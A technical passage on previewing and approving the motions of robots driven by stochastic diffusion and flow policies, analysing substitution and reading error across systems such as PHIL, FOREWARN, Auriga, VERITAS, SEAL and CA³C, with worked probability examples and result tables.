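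In the studies of 105 and 240 runs, people labelled whether each video showed the task succeeding. The studies therefore tested the world model rather than viewers' ability to spot a bad prediction. In the 105-run study, seven of the ten videos that appeared to show success corresponded to failures on the real robot, even though the labellers may have read every video correctly.

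## Previewing a policy that samples its motion

A world model predicts what will happen if the robot carries out a given chunk of actions. Even an accurate prediction leaves substitution error if a stochastic policy then samples a different chunk to execute.

### How random noise becomes a route

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, generated robot actions much as a world model generates video, by removing noise a little at a time. The software first fills an action chunk with random numbers. A chunk of 30 steps, with seven numbers per step for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, starts as 210 of them. A network then estimates the noise in the chunk, given the latest camera images and robot state $O$, and the software removes some of it:

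$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \eta\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is the chunk with $k$ rounds remaining, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $\eta$ is a small amount of fresh noise. After the last round, the robot can execute $A^0$. In the real-robot experiments, ten rounds took about 0.1 seconds.

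Randomness enters through both the starting numbers and $\eta$. According to Chi and colleagues, the starting numbers help determine which kind of motion the chunk settles into, and the fresh noise lets the chunk switch between kinds before it settles.

Flow-matching policies leave out the fresh noise. A network learns a velocity for every point in the space of possible chunks, and the software follows it from the random start $z$ to a finished chunk. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes both kinds of policy as

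$$a = G_\theta(s, z),$$

where $s$ is the robot's situation and $a$ the resulting actions. For a flow policy, the same $s$ and $z$ always give the same $a$.

A flow can turn one bell curve into two routes. Suppose the policy chooses only how far to the left or right of the glass to pass, and 80% of the demonstrations went left. Each starting value is drawn from a standard normal curve. The paths of a flow cannot cross, so the values keep their order, with the lowest 80% ending up on the left and the rest on the right. The dividing line is at 0.84, so a start of 0.83 sends the arm left and 0.85 sends it right.

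Real chunks have hundreds of dimensions and less tidy boundaries, but they can be just as sensitive to noise. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Noise to Control* that small changes in a diffusion policy's noise can cause large, unpredictable changes in the trajectory.

### How often a second draw differs

Suppose the software shows the approver one draw from this policy and the robot then executes a second, independent one. The two match if both go left or both go right, so the chance of a mismatch is

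$$1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32.$$

The risk also depends on which route the approver saw. The robot takes the other route 20% of the time after a preview of the left route and 80% of the time after a preview of the right route, though the two previews look equally definite.

More routes make a mismatch more likely. In one experiment in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned to put a fork in a bowl from 100 demonstrations, 25 for each of four combinations of grasp and release height. If a policy reproduced those proportions exactly, two draws would use different combinations 75% of the time.

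Drawing more samples helps, but the preview can still miss an infrequent failure. If the policy knocks the glass in 5% of its chunks, the probability that none of ten samples will show it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The robot draws new samples as it works. Over eight independent chunks, the 5% behaviour occurs at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. If the approver previews ten samples drawn beforehand, then on about one trip in five all ten are clean and the robot still knocks the glass.

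Successive chunks are not really independent. Chi and colleagues tested a policy that pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. It used both routes across rollouts but kept to one within each. Once the arm is to the left of the glass, the camera images show a scene in which continuing left is natural. If the first draw decided the whole trip, a 5% behaviour would appear on 5% of trips instead of 34%. That is plausible for a choice of route, but a clumsy release or a slip can happen on any attempt, whatever came before.

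The policy is most likely to switch routes while both are still open. According to Zhan and colleagues, independent noise can make consecutive chunks follow incompatible strategies even when the images have hardly changed. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) also describes abrupt switches at the boundaries between chunks. A preview made while the arm is still in front of the glass is therefore less reliable than one made after the arm has started to go round it.

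Some policies may vary much less than this example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions how much generative policies learn several distinct ways of acting on popular benchmarks, including benchmarks chosen for that purpose. Anyone building a preview can check their policy by drawing 100 chunks from the same camera image. If the chunks nearly coincide, any one of them is a fair preview of the next chunk.

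### A preview that changes twice a second

PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a headset system by Jiang and colleagues, previews the robot's next 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. The operator can interrupt the moving robot but does not approve its motion in advance. After half a second, the system replans and replaces the last 20 steps with a new chunk, so two thirds of every preview never runs as shown.

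The operator sees three predictions of where the gripper will be 1.2 seconds from now: one immediately, one after 0.5 seconds and one after 1.0 seconds. The robot executes the third, which has been on display for only 0.2 seconds by then. Every action is visible in its final form for less than half a second before it runs, so the operator has hardly any time to notice a problem and squeeze the trigger.

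In practice, the operator has to react to the earlier versions, which are forecasts of what the policy will probably choose later. These forecasts are useful to the extent that successive chunks agree, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how closely they do.

If a policy predicts $H$ steps and is queried every $B$ steps, the robot discards a fraction $1 - B/H$ of each prediction. If PHIL queried the policy only every 30 steps, the robot would run the whole preview, but it would ignore new camera images for 1.5 seconds at a time. A longer prediction would give earlier warning, but the robot would discard more of it. Chi and colleagues chose their own settings to balance consistent motion against quick reactions, with no human viewer in mind.

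Several methods make successive chunks fit together better, and they affect a preview in different ways. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes temporal ensembling, which combines the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks. This makes the motion smoother, but the robot may then follow a blend that matches none of the displayed predictions.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) treats the problem like filling in the missing part of a picture. The actions that will run while the policy is still computing stay fixed, and the software generates the rest of the new chunk to be compatible with what remains of the old one. This should make a preview last longer, but the preview is not binding because the robot can still respond to new images. In PHIL, the robot drops the old chunk when a new one arrives, without fixing any actions or making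 the two chunks compatible.

### What PHIL's previews improved

Jiang and colleagues built PHIL to collect better training data. In one task, a Franka arm had to put a pot on a stove, place a carrot in the pot and close the lid. The operator stepped in when the trails showed the gripper missing the carrot, or heading for the pot before picking up the carrot.

The software treats the predictions that the policy makes while the operator steers as rejected chunks. It pairs each one, $A^-$, with the next 30 actions that the robot really performed, $A^+$. Training then minimises

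$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ell_\theta(A^-) - \ell_\theta(A^+)\right]\right),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a chunk, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss separates the two chunks. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the correction over its own rejected prediction. The policy also keeps practising on the original demonstrations.

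The researchers mainly compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, an older method in which the policy simply imitates the operator's corrections. HG-DAgger's operators wore no headset and stepped in when an error happened or looked likely. Each method used five episodes of corrections, and the researchers ran 25 trials per condition. A diffusion policy succeeded in an average of 44.0% of trials after HG-DAgger and 70.3% after PHIL, across tasks and numbers of demonstrations. For a VLA called X-VLA, the averages were 57.8% and 76.9%.

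These comparisons changed both the display and the training method. The researchers separated the two effects in a further experiment that used the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. The mixed data came from two episodes with previews and three without.

| Training | Corrections collected | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
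| Imitation | Without previews | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation | With previews | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference | Without previews | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | With previews | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With plain imitation, collecting corrections with previews raised success on two of the four tasks, made no difference on the banana task and lowered success on the towel task. With preference training, it raised success on all four tasks, by 8 to 32 percentage points.

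Mixing the data hurt preference training so much that, on three of the four tasks, the policy ended up worse than before it was trained on any corrections. Imitation, by contrast, did best with mixed data, averaging within two points of PHIL's best result. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the value of mixing depends on the training method. Perhaps the preference pairs conflicted, with some favouring a recovery movement where others favoured carrying on.

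With 25 trials per cell, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will often score 10 percentage points too high or too low. The gap between 52% and 54% is therefore not evidence of a real difference, but a gain on all four tasks is harder to explain by chance.

Previews also reduced the policies' unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained by imitation on corrections collected without previews made 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections collected with previews. An operator who steps in early has less to undo, so the corrections contain fewer recoveries for the policy to copy.

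None of these figures measures how accurately the operators judged the previews. If an operator takes over just as a new prediction appears and steers for two seconds, the headset shows four predictions in that time. The software counts the last as accepted and the other three as rejected, but one of those three may have been good and the operator slow to let go. A direct test would be to let the robot carry out some of the rejected predictions, with nothing fragile in reach, and count how many failed.

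### Forecasts that assume nothing changes

A preview can also look further ahead than the policy has planned. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, using simulation and mainly a car in heavy traffic. Their agent samples one new action at every step, but the software draws the forecast by assuming that the agent will repeat its current action for ten steps, or one second.

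Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the current action turns it by 11 degrees per second. The forecast puts the car a metre to the side after one second. If the agent straightens the wheel after a tenth of a second, the car ends up only about 20 centimetres to the side, and the person has seen a swerve that doesn't happen. A forecast can also look safe just before the agent draws a bad action.

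The forecasts were still useful for training. Five students with driving licences supervised the agent and were told to take over only if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. The agent reached a 76% success rate within 10,000 steps, or 12 minutes, while the best competing method reached 46%. The driving display showed safe forecasts in green and those ending in a collision in red, so the students did not have to spot every collision themselves.

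As with PHIL, much of the gain came from preference training. In separate experiments, Cai and colleagues replaced the person with a trained network that took over whenever the forecast showed the agent crashing, leaving the road or driving too slowly. The agent succeeded 81% of the time with preference training and 42% with imitation alone. Because the network doesn't misread forecasts, these results don't measure how well people read them.

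The method also applies each correction to the first few predicted states, assuming the person would make the same correction there. In the driving task, four steps worked best. Over longer stretches, the benefit levelled off and then reversed, because a correction that suits the current state may be wrong half a second later.

### Showing several draws at once

Drawing several samples can show the approver that the policy might take more than one route. *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples ten chunks from the VLA π0.5 at each step and draws the predicted paths as a bundle in a headset. The people wearing the headset use handheld grippers to demonstrate tasks such as folding a shirt, so no robot moves and nobody approves a motion.

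Predictions take about 300 milliseconds to arrive. If the wearer's hand is moving at 30 centimetres a second, it has moved nine centimetres by then, so the bundle starts behind the hand. An approver looking at a stationary arm would not have this problem.

The software also scores how far the person departs from the samples. For samples $\hat{a}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{a}^{(M)}$ and the person's action $a$, the score is

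$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m d(\hat{a}^{(m)}, a) - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m \ne n} d(\hat{a}^{(m)}, \hat{a}^{(n)}).$$

The second term lowers the score when the samples differ, so the system is less likely to penalise someone for choosing one of several valid options.

This score measures disagreement with the samples, not danger. Suppose eight of the ten samples pass 10 cm to the left of the glass's centre and two pass 10 cm to the right. A person who goes left scores 0.4, one who goes right scores 12.4, and one who goes straight through the glass scores 6.4. An approval system that used this score as a warning would warn more strongly about the safe route on the right than about hitting the glass.

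Xu and colleagues also compared a round of data collection that used the headset's guidance with one that didn't. Without guidance, the policy's success rate fell from 80% to 40% at folding clothes and from 40% to 15% at stacking cubes. With guidance, the rates rose to 90% and 55%. The guidance included both the bundle of paths and markers at places where people and the policy had disagreed before, so how much the paths alone contributed is unknown. The guidance was also meant to keep demonstrations close to what the policy already did, whereas an approver needs to notice when what the policy does is wrong.

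It is also unclear how many paths a person can take in. PHIL draws two trails for each prediction, so ten samples would produce 20 trails that change twice a second. In the collision study by Rosen and colleagues, people with a headset needed about 12 seconds to judge one motion, and at that pace ten motions would take two minutes. People can probably judge a tight bundle as a single path, but this would not help when the samples spread out, which is when the approver most needs to look closely.

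### Six candidates from a hundred samples

Grouping similar samples leaves fewer to inspect. FOREWARN, a system by Wu and colleagues, samples 100 motion plans from a diffusion policy and narrows them to six candidates. A world model predicts the outcome of each candidate. A vision-language model then describes the outcomes in words and picks the plan that best suits the task. For example, when the instruction was to serve a guest a cup of water, grasping the handle was better than grasping the cup with a finger inside it.

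With this selection, the success rate rose from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of crisps, and from 10% to 70% for the fork task. The policies could evidently produce good motions but often sampled bad ones. In these experiments, the selection took 3.7 seconds and involved no person.

A person could choose from the same six candidates, but depending on how the software makes them, some may be motions the policy never generated. The paper's appendix describes clustering the 100 plans by similarity and averaging each cluster, which may produce such motions. The main text instead names non-maximum suppression, which normally keeps selected samples unchanged and drops their near-duplicates, so each candidate would be a motion the policy generated.

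An average can misrepresent the routes in a cluster. If some routes pass to the left of the glass and others to the right, their average goes through it, as with averaged demonstrations, though an approver would at least see that something was wrong.

The other case is harder to notice. Suppose 19 plans in a cluster pass 10 cm from the centre of the glass and one heads straight for it. The average passes at 9.5 cm and looks as safe as the rest. The 100 samples almost certainly included the dangerous motion, but averaging removed it from the display.

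Six equally bold lines also hide how common each motion is, since one may represent 60 samples and another only two. This doesn't matter if the robot executes the chosen candidate, much as *Auriga Technical Report* describes for a motion that its model has accepted. But if the policy samples a new motion, the approver has in effect accepted the whole range of motions and needs to know how often each one occurs.

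Even a chosen sample may change before it runs. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system from the same group that first picks a candidate by its predicted appearance, then adjusts the actions to improve the predicted contact. The adjusted actions stay close to the originals, but a person who had approved the candidate would not have seen the final version.

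Zhang and colleagues offer another way to cover the range of motions. Their policy takes an extra input, a short code that describes the style of motion, and they train it so that similar codes give similar trajectories. Instead of relying on random draws, a designer could choose codes spread evenly across the range and show one motion for each. This would be good for showing different strategies, but it could miss a rare mistake that has no code of its own.

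### Whether a rare dangerous motion would appear

Ten clean samples are weak evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that hit the glass in 26% of its draws would produce ten clean samples about 5% of the time. A policy that hit it in 3% of its draws would produce 100 clean samples about as often. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of draws, a reviewer would need 299 samples, far more than anyone could look through.

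Software could instead check every sample for clearance and show the approver a typical motion together with the one that comes closest to the glass. This would avoid the problem with averages, but only for dangers that the software can measure. If the glass is missing from its model of the kitchen, the software can't identify the worst sample. The approver might also reject many good motions because of a bad one that the robot was unlikely to draw.

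Samples from the current camera image also cover only the next chunk, and the arm may not reach the glass in that time. Continuing each sample in a simulator or a world model would cover the rest of the trip. Ten rollouts of eight chunks each contain 80 draws. If the draws were independent and the predictions accurate, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of chunks would appear in at least one rollout more than 98% of the time. The approver would still have to spot it, perhaps in only one of the 80 chunks.

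## Holding the robot to the motion that was shown

Software can also reduce substitution error by limiting what the robot may do after the approver accepts a motion. It can replay the exact chunk that was shown, hold the policy's random noise fixed, pick the new sample closest to the accepted path, or stop the robot when it moves outside a stated tolerance.

### Replaying the stored commands

The simplest of these is to save the commands that generated the preview and send them to the controller. Substitution error is then zero, even for a stochastic policy. But chunks are short, and each of PHIL's covers only 1.5 seconds of motion.

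To cover the whole trip to the sink, the software could run the policy in a digital twin or a world model and store every command from that rollout. The stored commands would include the policy's reactions to simulated images. If the cup slipped in simulation and the policy grasped it again, the real arm would also make the second grasp, even if the real cup had not slipped.

A replayed motion doesn't respond to anything in the real kitchen either, so a robot that replays also needs a rule for when to stop.

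### Auriga's preview and tolerance check

Auriga, software that lets a general-purpose model control two simulated arms, combines replay with such a rule. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes a complete sequence, such as approaching an object, closing the gripper, lifting, carrying and releasing. Auriga plans the whole sequence and makes any adjustments before anything moves, so the preview includes them. If it can't plan one part, the arms stay still and Auriga reports to the model which part failed and why.

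The preview draws the gripper paths and arm positions on the camera image and shows how long each part will take. It also estimates the clearance between the arms, the objects they hold and any obstacles the model has declared. These estimates are only advice, and the model decides whether to go ahead.

Auriga then replays the trajectory without replanning. It does the same for motions requested by programs that the model writes. The model may skip the review to save time, but Auriga still compiles a preview and runs only the previewed motion. Substitution error can therefore be zero even when nobody has looked at the preview.

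After each movement, Auriga compares the gripper's measured position and orientation with the preview. The default tolerance is 10 mm and 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees), and the model can change both for each movement. If the gripper is further off than that, the arm stops and holds its pose. The model receives the size of the error, a list of the parts that did not run and a new camera image. Auriga doesn't correct the motion, so the model has to preview another one.

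The default tolerance allows more than 10 mm of error at the tip of a long object held in the gripper. If the tip of a spoon is 20 cm from the gripper, a rotation error of 0.15 radians moves it 3 cm. With the 10 mm of position error added, the tip could be 4 cm from its place in the preview without triggering a stop, which would use up two thirds of a 6 cm clearance.

The check also comes at the end of a movement, so it cannot prevent a collision during that movement. *Auriga Technical Report* describes an episode in which the robot's wrist hit the flap of a box while the arm was lowering a toy car into it. The arm ended up 8.2 cm too high, and the collision pushed the box across the table. The check then stopped the robot from continuing the plan from the wrong position.

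A gripper can also follow its path perfectly and still drop what it was holding. In another episode, a block slipped onto the table during a transfer, and Auriga reported the motion as completed. To catch such failures, the model can place checkpoints where the robot pauses and takes a new picture, either every time or only if the fingers have closed further than expected.

### How much the preview contributed

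Auriga's main test was RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 episodes, the highest rate on the leaderboard. The benchmark's reference interface, with the same model, reached 22.5%. On the smaller set of 210 episodes, Auriga's 59.2% closed

$$\frac{59.2-22.5}{76.2-22.5} \approx 68\%$$

of the gap between the reference interface (22.5%) and moving objects without an arm (76.2%).

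This improvement can't all be attributed to the preview, because Auriga also gave the model 3D measurements, let it set goals for the fingertips instead of the wrist, and ran it at a higher reasoning effort than the reference interface did. PyRUA-Lean, a different system that uses the same model and reasoning effort as Auriga, reached 50.4% on the full benchmark.

The researchers also removed parts of Auriga one at a time.

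| Part removed | Successes without it | Successes with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Preview before execution | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Clearance estimates | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Stop on divergence | 34 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| 3D measurement tools | 30 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The full system's score varies because the researchers used different sets of ten tasks. Without the preview, the system had six fewer successes, a drop of 12 percentage points, which is much smaller than the 37-point improvement on the 210 episodes. With only 50 cases per version, this drop could be due to chance. There is still some direct evidence that the preview could help. Without it, the model started 4.3 unreviewed motions per episode, and about one of them carried a collision risk that the preview would have reported.

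This experiment tests whether seeing a motion in advance helps, but not whether holding the robot to that motion helps, because the version without a preview also planned each motion in full before running it. None of the experiments let the robot replan after the model had accepted a preview, so Auriga's results don't show how much harm substitution error would have done.

Stopping on divergence made little difference to the number of successes, but frequent pauses seem to have reduced it. When the robot stopped for inspection after every gripper action that a later movement depended on, it paused 13.8 times per episode and succeeded in 37 of 50 cases instead of 42.

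### A human approver in a moving kitchen

An average episode in Auriga took 18.8 minutes of real time, but the simulator pauses while the model is thinking or examining a preview. The arms and objects are therefore exactly where they were when planning began.

Auriga's tolerance check wouldn't prevent a collision if someone moved the glass into the arm's path. It compares only the gripper with the preview, so it would react after the arm had hit the glass. A real system would also have to track the objects in the kitchen.

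A human approver would also reintroduce errors in reading the preview. Auriga gives its model estimated clearances and timings, and the model can request further measurements. A person looking at lines on a camera image may misjudge depth, and would need the clearances in a form they can read quickly.

On the other hand, Auriga's long motions would suit a human reviewer. In 15 trials of swapping two T-shaped blocks, Auriga sent the robot 3.1 motions per episode, while the reference interface sent 33.4 for a similar amount of movement. People with headsets needed 12 seconds per motion in the collision study. At that rate, reviewing each motion once would take about 37 seconds with Auriga and nearly seven minutes with the reference interface. Longer motions probably take longer to judge, so the real difference would be smaller.

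Rejecting a motion is also easier for the model than it would be for a person, because the model writes the revision itself. Near the end of one episode, with 55 simulator steps left, it previewed a correction that needed 95 steps, then one that needed 57, then one that needed 51, which worked. A person would need a quick way to tell the robot what to change, such as dragging the path away from the glass.

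Auriga's model sets its own tolerances. A human approver should be able to see them, because approving a path means approving every motion within its tolerance. The display could draw the tolerance as a tube around the path, so the approver could see whether it touches the glass.

### Fixing the random noise

A policy that has to respond to new camera images can't replay old commands, but it can reuse its random noise. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) aims to raise the success rate of a diffusion or flow policy by using one constant noise vector instead of redrawing it. According to *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026), the method searches for a vector that works well across many observations.

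Constant noise would also make a preview of the next chunk exact, as long as the rest of the sampling is deterministic and the robot starts before the image changes.

The policy can still change route when it replans. Suppose it passes to the left of the glass for any starting value below 0.84, which covers 80% of draws. If the software fixes the value at 0.80, the preview shows the arm going left. But if the next camera image lowers the share of left routes to 78%, the cutoff falls to 0.77 and the same value sends the arm right. A fixed value of zero would be much safer, because the policy would switch only if the share of left routes fell below 50%. If a designer can choose the starting value, it makes sense to pick one well inside the range for the accepted route.

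Some policies also add noise after the start. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds it at each of ten steps, during testing as well as training. To reproduce a chunk from such a policy, the software would have to save all the noise samples or the random seed used to generate them.

The choice of noise vector also affects quality. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that, with the same policy and observation, different noise produces chunks that differ substantially in how far they stray from a human demonstration. A badly chosen constant vector could make the robot repeat the same mistake every time. The approver would have a good chance of seeing that mistake in the preview, whereas a rare mistake from fresh noise could easily be missing from it.

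### Choosing the sample closest to an accepted path

The software can also let the policy sample freely and then discard the samples that don't fit, instead of controlling the noise. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) describes VERITAS, a system that does this with a line drawn on the camera image.

At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object to handle, and a detector finds it in the image. The vision-language model then draws a series of points that the gripper should pass through. This trace stays the same for the whole task. Each time the policy acts, it samples five chunks, and the software projects each chunk's predicted gripper positions onto the image. The robot runs the chunk whose projected path is closest to the trace. The comparison takes less than a millisecond.

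Zhang and Shah report that VERITAS raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, without retraining the policies. Other ways of scoring the samples, including simple hand-written rules, also helped in simulation, so following a trace isn't the only way to improve results.

Nobody approved the traces in these experiments, but a person could accept or redraw each one. The robot would then keep choosing the samples that best fit the approved trace while still responding to new images. This looks like a good compromise between replaying a motion and leaving the policy unconstrained, but it has several gaps.

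The best of five samples may still be a bad match. If 20% of a policy's samples pass to the right of the glass and the approver has accepted that route, the chance that all five go left is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. VERITAS would then run the left-hand sample closest to the line. To hold the robot to the approved route, the software would have to set a maximum distance from the line and either stop or draw more samples if none fell within it. With 20 samples, the chance that none goes right is about 1%.

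The distance is also only two-dimensional, so from a camera directly in front of the counter, a path behind the glass can look the same as one through it. The score measures distance to the nearest part of the trace, so it doesn't seem to penalise a chunk that follows the line too fast or backwards. A second camera would help with depth, and comparing positions at matching times would help with speed and direction.

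Zhang and Shah acknowledge that a trace drawn at the start may fail if the scene changes quickly. They also point out that their method can choose only from the motions the policy proposes, so the robot will hit the glass if every sampled motion would hit it.

Picking an actual sample avoids the averaged routes that can mislead an approver. KeyStone, a method that *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* describes, does this by grouping similar samples and running the most central member of the largest group. But KeyStone favours the policy's most common motion, which may not be the one the approver accepted.

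### Checking actions against a written plan

Some VLAs write down what they will do before they do it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the VLA π0 that writes short steps such as "pick up the soup" and then generates the actions. In their tests on familiar tasks, the written steps were always correct, and most failures came from actions that didn't carry them out. For example, the robot might write that it will pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

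Their method, SEAL, samples ten action sequences for each written step and runs each one in a copy of the simulator until the policy is ready to write its next step. GPT-4o then judges whether the robot has completed the step, using an image from the start of the episode, the predicted final image and the written step. The real run uses the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of episodes on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, it outperformed the other methods by up to 15 percentage points. With a different camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points ahead of the next-best method.

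An approver could quickly read the written step instead of studying a trajectory, but "Put the cup in the sink" doesn't specify the route, and SEAL checks only the result. If the cup ends up in the sink, the motion passes even if the arm came within a millimetre of the glass or bumped it without knocking it over. Checking images from along the way, or the contacts that a simulator records, would catch more.

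SEAL's predictions in the tests were also nearly perfect, because they came from copies of the simulator in which the robot then acted. For real robots, Wu and colleagues suggest using a world model or a digital twin. The robot would then replay commands that the policy chose from predicted images, so any errors in the prediction would become physical errors. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly about fine contact between the gripper and the object.

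### When the robot should keep to its prediction

Replaying a long motion makes the preview more reliable but leaves the robot less able to react. How much that matters depends on what changes during the motion. An arm crossing an empty counter does nearly as well without camera feedback for three seconds, but an arm closing its fingers on a cup may need to correct its position several times a second.

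Frequent replanning has costs too, because each new sample can take a different route. Malhotra, Liu and Finn (2025), in *Self-Guided Action Diffusion*, let the robot replan often but pull each new chunk towards the previous one. While the policy is removing noise, the software adjusts the chunk to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} 0.5^{\,j}\,\lVert \hat a_j - a_j^{\text{prior}}\rVert^2,$$

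where $\hat a_j$ and $a_j^{\text{prior}}$ are the new and old predictions for the same moment, and $n$ is the number of steps that overlap. A separate setting controls how strong the pull is.

The researchers tested this on a task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block toward a target that was either stationary or moving at different speeds. When the robot replanned after every action, the pull improved performance by 9% with the stationary target and by 26.5% with the fastest-moving one. When the robot ran 16 actions before replanning, the pull made no real difference. This suggests that a robot can keep to one strategy and still adjust the details as things move, which is what an approver would usually want.

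The pull, though, is towards the previous prediction rather than the one the approver saw. If each new chunk shifts the path by one centimetre, the arm could be eight centimetres off the approved path after eight chunks without any single large change. The weights also halve with every step, so the tenth overlapping action counts about 1/500 as much as the first. To keep the robot near an approved path, the software would have to pull towards that path throughout. Malhotra and colleagues tuned the strength of the pull by hand for each task, and too strong a pull made some policies worse.

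Another approach is to keep following a prediction until it stops matching the camera images. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world action model that predicts 64 actions together with future video. While the robot moves, a small network called FFDC compares the latest camera image with the predicted video, the remaining actions and the instruction. FFDC outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the policy replans if the score falls below 0.5. Each check takes 0.015 seconds.

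On six real tasks with a two-armed robot, the results were:

| When the policy replans | Success | Average time | Predictions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 actions | 65.8% | 84.4 s | 25.4 |
| After 64 actions | 61.7% | 38.8 s | 6.4 |
| When FFDC's confidence drops, or after 64 actions | 75.0% | 41.1 s | 6.6 |

The robot reacted when necessary and took only about two seconds longer than with fixed blocks of 64 actions. The advantage was smaller in simulation, where the policy succeeded 88.2% of the time with FFDC and 87.4% with fixed blocks of 64 across 50 tasks with varied scenes. Replanning more often, every 16 actions, lowered the same policy's success rate to 83.8%.

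This scheme helps an approver because most of a preview runs as shown. In one run, the robot completed its first 64 actions, stopped 16 actions into the second chunk, and finished the task with a new chunk of 19. But someone who had approved the second chunk would not have approved the third. The software would have to either request approval for each new chunk, which would mean about seven approvals per run, or let the robot continue on a path that nobody had approved.

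FFDC also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its judgements with matching simulated runs in which the robot always completed its 64 actions. The robot failed in 77.8% of the runs where FFDC would have replanned and in 31.6% of those where it would have continued. Because FFDC's training examples separate actions that work from actions that fail, it may not flag a motion that completes the task in a way the approver would dislike.

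Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, decide how far to follow a prediction before the robot moves. Their method, CA³C, samples three chunks and uses a world model to predict what each would lead to. It uses the same noise in all three predictions, so that any differences come mainly from the actions. At each future step $k$ it computes

$$U_k = \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_k^{(i)} - \bar z_k\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_k^{(i)} - z_0\rVert^2},$$

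where $z_0$ represents the current scene, $z_k^{(i)}$ the scene predicted for chunk $i$, and $\bar z_k$ the average of the three predictions. The ratio is the share of the predicted change on which the chunks disagree.

As a simplified example, suppose $z$ is the cup's sideways position. If the three chunks move it 9, 10 and 11 cm left, $U_k$ is less than 0.01. If two move it 10 cm left and one moves it 10 cm right, $U_k$ is 0.89. CA³C looks for the step at which this disagreement starts to rise faster. The robot runs the chunk closest to the average prediction up to that step, then replans.

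In simulated tasks with altered robot positions and object layouts, CA³C raised the success rate of π0.5 from 88.1%, when it replanned after every five actions, to 93.5%. In a smaller test, replanning after every eight or ten actions instead gave 92.9%, so most of the benefit was available without predicting anything. On a real robot, CA³C raised the success rate from 67% to 72% over 100 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

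CA³C could still be useful for deciding how much of a motion to show. A display could draw the path only as far as the three chunks agree and leave the rest blank or faint. In these experiments, the drawn path would have covered at most ten actions, or half a second at PHIL's speed, so an approver would need a policy whose chunks agree for much longer.

Agreement among three chunks is also weaker evidence than it looks. With the policy that goes left 80% of the time, all three take the same route past the glass in 52% of cases. The display would then present that route as certain, although the policy sometimes takes the other one. Li and colleagues warn that an inaccurate world model can also produce false agreement. If the model predicts that the glass stays standing whatever the arm does, all three predicted futures will match even if one chunk would knock it over.

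## Predictable and legible motion

Holding a robot to an approved motion reduces substitution error. Reading error depends partly on the motion itself, because some motions are easier to anticipate or interpret than others, whether in a preview or on the real arm.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently. Suppose the gripper is about to pick up the cup, which stands next to the glass. Predictability applies to the approver, who typed the instruction and so knows that the target is the cup, but wonders how the arm will get there. Legibility applies to someone who has just walked into the kitchen, sees the arm moving and wonders which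 of the two objects it will take.

Predictable motion may not be legible, though roboticists had often assumed it would be. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to explain why. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, but write more carefully when someone else has to read their writing.

### How the two scores work

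Both scores start from a cost $C$, which represents whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi]),$$

so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

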